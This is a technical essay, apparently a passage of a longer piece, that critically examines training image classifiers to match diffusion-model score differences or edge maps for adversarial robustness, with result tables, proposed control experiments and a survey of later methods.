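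### The loss and its targets

For a training image x of class y, they minimised

cross-entropy(x, y) + λ Σₖ (1 − cos(∇zₖ(x), g(x, k)))

where zₖ is the logit for class k, g(x, k) is the target direction for that class, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over every class, not just the true one. For CIFAR-100, they used ten randomly chosen classes in each iteration to save computation. They computed the targets before training.

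The network is not trained on adversarially altered images. Training on such images is enough to make a classifier robust, so using them would have made it impossible to tell whether the gradients contributed anything. For the same reason, the method, unlike some earlier ones, does not copy the gradients of an already robust classifier.

Their main target is the score difference at one intermediate timestep t. They apply it at the clean image x by assuming that log p(y | x) ≈ log p(y | x_t), where x_t is the noised image, but similar values don't guarantee similar gradients.

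The rival targets are steps r − x from the image to a representative r of the target class. They tried three representatives:

- one arbitrary training image of the class, the same for every x
- the mean of all training images of the class
- the image closest to x in pixel space, from a limited sample of the class

An ideal class-conditional denoiser returns the class mean at very high noise and the nearest neighbour at very low noise. The experiment therefore roughly compares diffusion targets at high, low and intermediate noise, except that the class mean and nearest neighbour correspond to single scores rather than score differences.

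### Accuracy under attack

Ganz and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. An L2 attack of radius 0.5 may change the image by any vector of length up to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each pixel value by about 2.3 grey levels. The table gives accuracy on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

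| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Transformer, clean | Transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% |
| One image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 78.06% | 15.47% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 78.98% | 13.73% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 79.00% | 13.91% |
| Score difference | 78.56% | 55.39% | 85.75% | 61.02% |
| L2 adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 72.81% | 42.99% |

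Training ResNet-18 to match the score difference works better than training it to match any of the simple targets, but it lowers clean accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as adversarial training does. On the transformer, matching the score difference beats adversarial training by 18 points and raises clean accuracy above that of standard training.

Against L∞ attacks, which can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained to match the score difference reached 23.97% accuracy. Adversarial training against L∞ attacks reached 37.59%, and the best simple target reached 13.50%. The gap between the score difference and the simple targets is wider than under L2 attacks.

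The pattern was similar on three other datasets, all with ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under L2 attacks.

| Dataset | Standard | Class mean | Score difference | L2 adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL (5,000 training images, 96 by 96 pixels) | 82.60%, 0.00% | 70.66%, 58.90% | 74.79%, 65.96% | 54.99%, 46.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36%, 0.00% | 58.89%, 19.94% | 55.94%, 29.25% | 58.05%, 30.51% |
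| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels) | 61.19%, 2.37% | 50.04%, 19.21% | 57.40%, 25.21% | not reported |

Matching the score difference clearly beats adversarial training in only two cases, and adversarial training is known to struggle in both. It needs many training images, and STL has very few. It also works poorly for transformers trained from scratch, as Ganz and colleagues point out. Their result is useful for anyone in those situations, but it is not evidence that matching scores is better in general.

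Adversarially trained networks are most robust to the kind of attack they were trained on. Against attacks with an L2 radius of 1, the ResNet-18 trained on score differences had 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the one adversarially trained at radius 0.5. The score-trained network also did better against five of seven other attacks, including blurring and reduced contrast.

Finally, the group added the penalty to adversarial training. For L2 adversarial training on ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73% against L2 attacks and from 19.63% to 23.52% against L∞ attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points. They used a larger network for TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the altered image. That network's accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% against L∞ attacks, from 57.41% to 62.66% against L2 attacks, and by 1.55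 points on clean images.

The tables don't show how much the results vary across random seeds. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of images alone, so I would not read much into the gain of 0.91 points. The gains of four or five points against the kind of attack not used in training are harder to explain by chance.

Training gradients directly could also make a classifier appear robust only because it misleads attacks that follow gradients. AutoAttack partly guards against this because it includes attacks that need only the classifier's outputs. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, note that AutoAttack has overcome such masking in practice, although it does not certify robustness. A more demanding test would use attacks designed for this defence, for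 example by making adversarial images with another robust network and testing the score-trained one on them.

### Why a matched direction makes a classifier robust

The penalty says nothing about the length of the gradient, yet it can shorten it. To first order, an attacker who wants to close a gap between two logits needs a change of size

gap / length of the gradient of the gap

Suppose the gap is 2, and its gradient has length 20 and a cosine similarity of 0.05 with some target. An attacker can then close the gap with a change of 0.1. If training removes everything perpendicular to the target and keeps the rest, the gradient's length falls to 20 × 0.05 = 1 and the attacker needs a change of 2. The classifier becomes twenty times as robust whether or not the target is correct, as long as the classes can be told apart along the target, so that the network can still classify.

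Ganz and colleagues' toy experiment shows the same thing. They placed two classes of points on a straight line in a plane, in alternating clusters about 45 apart, and let an attacker move each point by up to 15, too little to reach another cluster. A standard network's accuracy fell to 0%, while a network trained on nearest-neighbour targets kept 75.5%. Every step from one point on the line to another lies along the line, so these targets teach the network to ignore changes that move a point off the line. A target pointing to a poorly chosen point on the line would teach much the same thing.

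Robust accuracy can even be higher for a classifier whose gradient points in a wrong direction than for one whose gradient points in the right direction. For the two Gaussian classes from the earlier sections, suppose a linear classifier matches its target exactly and an attacker may move each image by up to 0.5.

| Target | Cosine with the optimal clean gradient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
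|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score difference, σ → 0 | 1 | 92% | 2% |
| Exact score difference, σ = 0.1 | 0.995 | 91% | 17% |
| Exact score difference, σ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 85% | 69% |
| Line joining the class means | 0.20 | 84% | 69% |

The most accurate target gives the least robust classifier, because the optimal classifier relies on a low-variance pixel that an attacker can easily change. Leaving this detail out of the target lowers clean accuracy by a few points but makes the classifier much more robust. The tradeoff may be less extreme for real photographs. But the experiment can't distinguish a correct target from a merely smooth one, and the score difference at an intermediate timestep is smooth.

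The drop in clean accuracy fits this account. The cross-entropy term pulls the network towards the gradients that work best for classifying clean images, and the penalty pulls it towards those of a classifier of noised images. If the two sets of gradients agreed, the penalty should lower clean accuracy only a little. On ResNet-18 it lowered it by 15 points, although limited network capacity or a poor balance between the terms could also explain some of the drop.

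### How much depends on the target

On ResNet-18, training with the class mean as the target gives 85% of the robust accuracy that training with the score difference gives. Using one arbitrary photograph per class does almost as well as using the class mean. If a classifier's logit gradients were exactly r − x, where r is the photograph for each class, it would pick the class whose photograph, out of ten, is nearest in pixel space, so r − x is a poor standard for judging gradients. Most of the robustness on this network therefore doesn't require accurate gradient directions.

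Training the transformer to match the best simple target gives only a quarter of the robust accuracy that matching the score difference does, so the choice of target clearly matters for this model. Two complications qualify this result.

Ganz and colleagues tuned the penalty weight λ separately for each target. On ResNet-18 they used 0.2 for the simple targets and 1.5 for the score difference, and on the transformer they used 0.1 and 3. Tuning each method is normal practice, and they suggest that better targets tolerate a larger λ. But they also found that raising λ makes a classifier trained on score differences more robust, so part of the gap in robustness may come from the heavier penalty. The class-mean networks had room to trade some clean accuracy for robustness. On ResNet-18 their clean accuracy was almost three points higher than the score-trained network's, and on the transformer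 it was only 1.5 points lower than with standard training. Plotting robust against clean accuracy over a range of λ for each target would give a fairer comparison.

The other complication is that the score differences contain far more information than the class means. The class means are ten images for the whole dataset, whereas the score differences are ten vectors of 3,072 numbers for every training image, computed by a largely convolutional network trained on the same dataset. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about how neighbouring pixels relate, so a transformer trained from scratch on 50,000 images probably has much to learn from these targets. This would explain why its clean accuracy rose. Ganz and colleagues attribute the rise to the penalty acting as a useful regulariser, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish whether the directions are accurate.

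They also judged the alignment by eye, from images changed strongly towards a target class. Larger values of λ gave more convincing changes and more robustness, which they interpreted as a correlation between alignment and robustness. But raising λ also strengthens every side effect of the penalty, such as shorter gradients, so the sweep can't isolate the effect of alignment. They could have reported the average cosine on test images without extra work, since it is one minus the average penalty per class. This would also have shown whether the networks learned to match the targets on new images.

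### A target with no class information

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same cosine loss, but their target was a map of the image's edges, which contains no information about the class. They computed the map by squaring the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness at each pixel and adding the squares. In each step they aligned the logit gradient of one class with this map, choosing the class at random but favoring those to which the network assigned higher probabilities. They used full-sized ImageNet photographs and a large transformer already trained on them, and attacked it with L∞ changes of up to 4/255.

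| Training | Clean | Attacked | Correlation of logit gradient with edges | Correlation of loss gradient with edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge target | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.16% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

(The correlations compare the logarithms of absolute values at each pixel, so they ignore sign.)

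Training with the edge target alone gave over 60% of the robustness of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. It is at least as good evidence that a target needn't be a class gradient to improve robustness, because an image's edge map is the same for "cat" and "truck", whereas the score differences for two classes generally point in different directions.

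The last two columns are consistent with this. The edge-trained network has the logit gradients most like edges, yet it is the least robust of the three treated networks. Its loss gradients resemble edges less than its logit gradients do, as one would expect if the network had met part of the target by adding the same function of the image to every logit. The penalty of Ganz and colleagues also acts on logit gradients, so their networks could have matched whatever the ten targets for an image have in common in a similar way.

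The penalty on gradient length specifies no direction, yet it came within five points of adversarial training and produced gradients that looked like the images. This result is hard to reconcile with the view of Ganz and colleagues that earlier length penalties neither promote nor show perceptual alignment. Srinivas and colleagues also found score-like gradients in networks trained with a length penalty. The result supports the idea that shorter gradients account for much of the effect of both kinds of training.

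Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also describe the earlier experiment's benefits on Tiny ImageNet as small. That is fair for L∞ attacks, where training to match the score difference gave only 5.50% accuracy, but less so for L2 attacks, where accuracy rose from 2.37% to 25.21%.

### Missing controls

A few more training runs could show which property of the score difference produces the robustness:

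- The unconditional score as the target for every class. If it works as well as the score difference, the class information contributes nothing.
- The score difference of another image with the same true and target classes. This keeps what is typical of the class and removes what is specific to the image.
- A random vector with the frequency spectrum of the score difference. This keeps only its smoothness.
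- Score differences at several timesteps, each with its own sweep of λ. Ganz and colleagues chose t by looking at the vectors, so nobody can tell from their results whether the most robust classifier comes from the most accurate reference.
- A length penalty tuned so that the gradients are as short as those of the score-trained network. Any remaining advantage would have to come from direction.

The closest control to a shuffled target is the rotated score that Kozyra and Reinert tried on MNIST. They used a different kind of penalty, so their result doesn't apply here, but their experiment shows that such controls are practical.

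Leaving out the true-class targets would also help, since they may be mostly estimation error but count as much in the loss as the targets for each of the other nine classes.

The activation function also matters when repeating the experiment. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the length penalty and got 6.82% robust accuracy with ReLU and 30.00% with the smoother GELU. With adversarial training, the choice changed robust accuracy by only one percentage point. Other losses on gradients may be similarly sensitive to the activation function.

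### Later methods

Kozyra and Reinert (2026) also took an unconditional score from a public CIFAR-10 diffusion model and added their penalty to several kinds of adversarial training. Without data augmentation, the penalty raised the accuracy of a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 under L∞ attacks from 22.0% to 29.4%. With random flips, the gain shrank to 1.3 points, and with both flips and crops, the penalty lowered accuracy from 34.4% to 25.7%. They suspect that the score model didn't fit the augmented images, though they didn't isolate this cause. Since most serious training uses augmentation, gains measured without it are weak evidence of what a score-based penalty adds in practice.

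*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* aligns the classifier's internal activations with those of a frozen diffusion model during adversarial training. This may transfer much of the same knowledge without requiring a choice of logit, score or evaluation point. But because the method doesn't use the score as a direction, it can't test the score as a reference direction.

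*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) compared two penalties on the input density implied by a classifier's logits, one that smooths the density and one that fits it to the data by score matching. Networks trained with the smoothing penalty were more robust to both L2 and L∞ attacks. The paper did not use a diffusion model, but its result again suggests that robustness depends more on how smooth the density is than on how accurately it fits the data.

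Two other approaches avoid the assumption that clean and noised images have the same class probabilities, because they train the classifier on noised images. The loss that Chao and colleagues proposed in 2022 takes a clean image c with label y, adds noise to get x, and minimises

‖∇ log p(y | x) + s(x) − (c − x)/σ²‖²

where s is an estimated unconditional score. For a given x and y, the last term averages to the class-conditional score, so the loss is lowest when the classifier's gradient equals the score difference. This loss needs no class-conditional diffusion model, it uses the log-probability gradient instead of the logit gradient, and it trains the gradient's length as well as its direction. Chao and colleagues wanted better image generation, not robustness, but their loss would make a cleaner test of the reference than the cosine penalty.

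*Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) trains one network to both classify and denoise. It notes that the gradient an attacker would use on a clean image is the limit of the noised gradient as σ goes to zero, and that this limit may be unstable. Training at moderate noise levels therefore doesn't determine how the classifier behaves on clean images.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) still cites Ganz and colleagues for the original claim that promoting perceptual alignment can increase robustness. It also describes a drawback from earlier work, which found that classifiers whose loss gradients lie closer to the data manifold are more vulnerable to model inversion, in which an attacker uses a classifier to reconstruct what its training images looked like.

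Score matching was never close to the best available defence. By 2023, the leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, had passed 80% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, while the score-trained networks reached 55% to 61% at the same radius. The leading networks were far larger and used adversarial training with extra images, so the gap reflects scale and data more than the choice of training targets.
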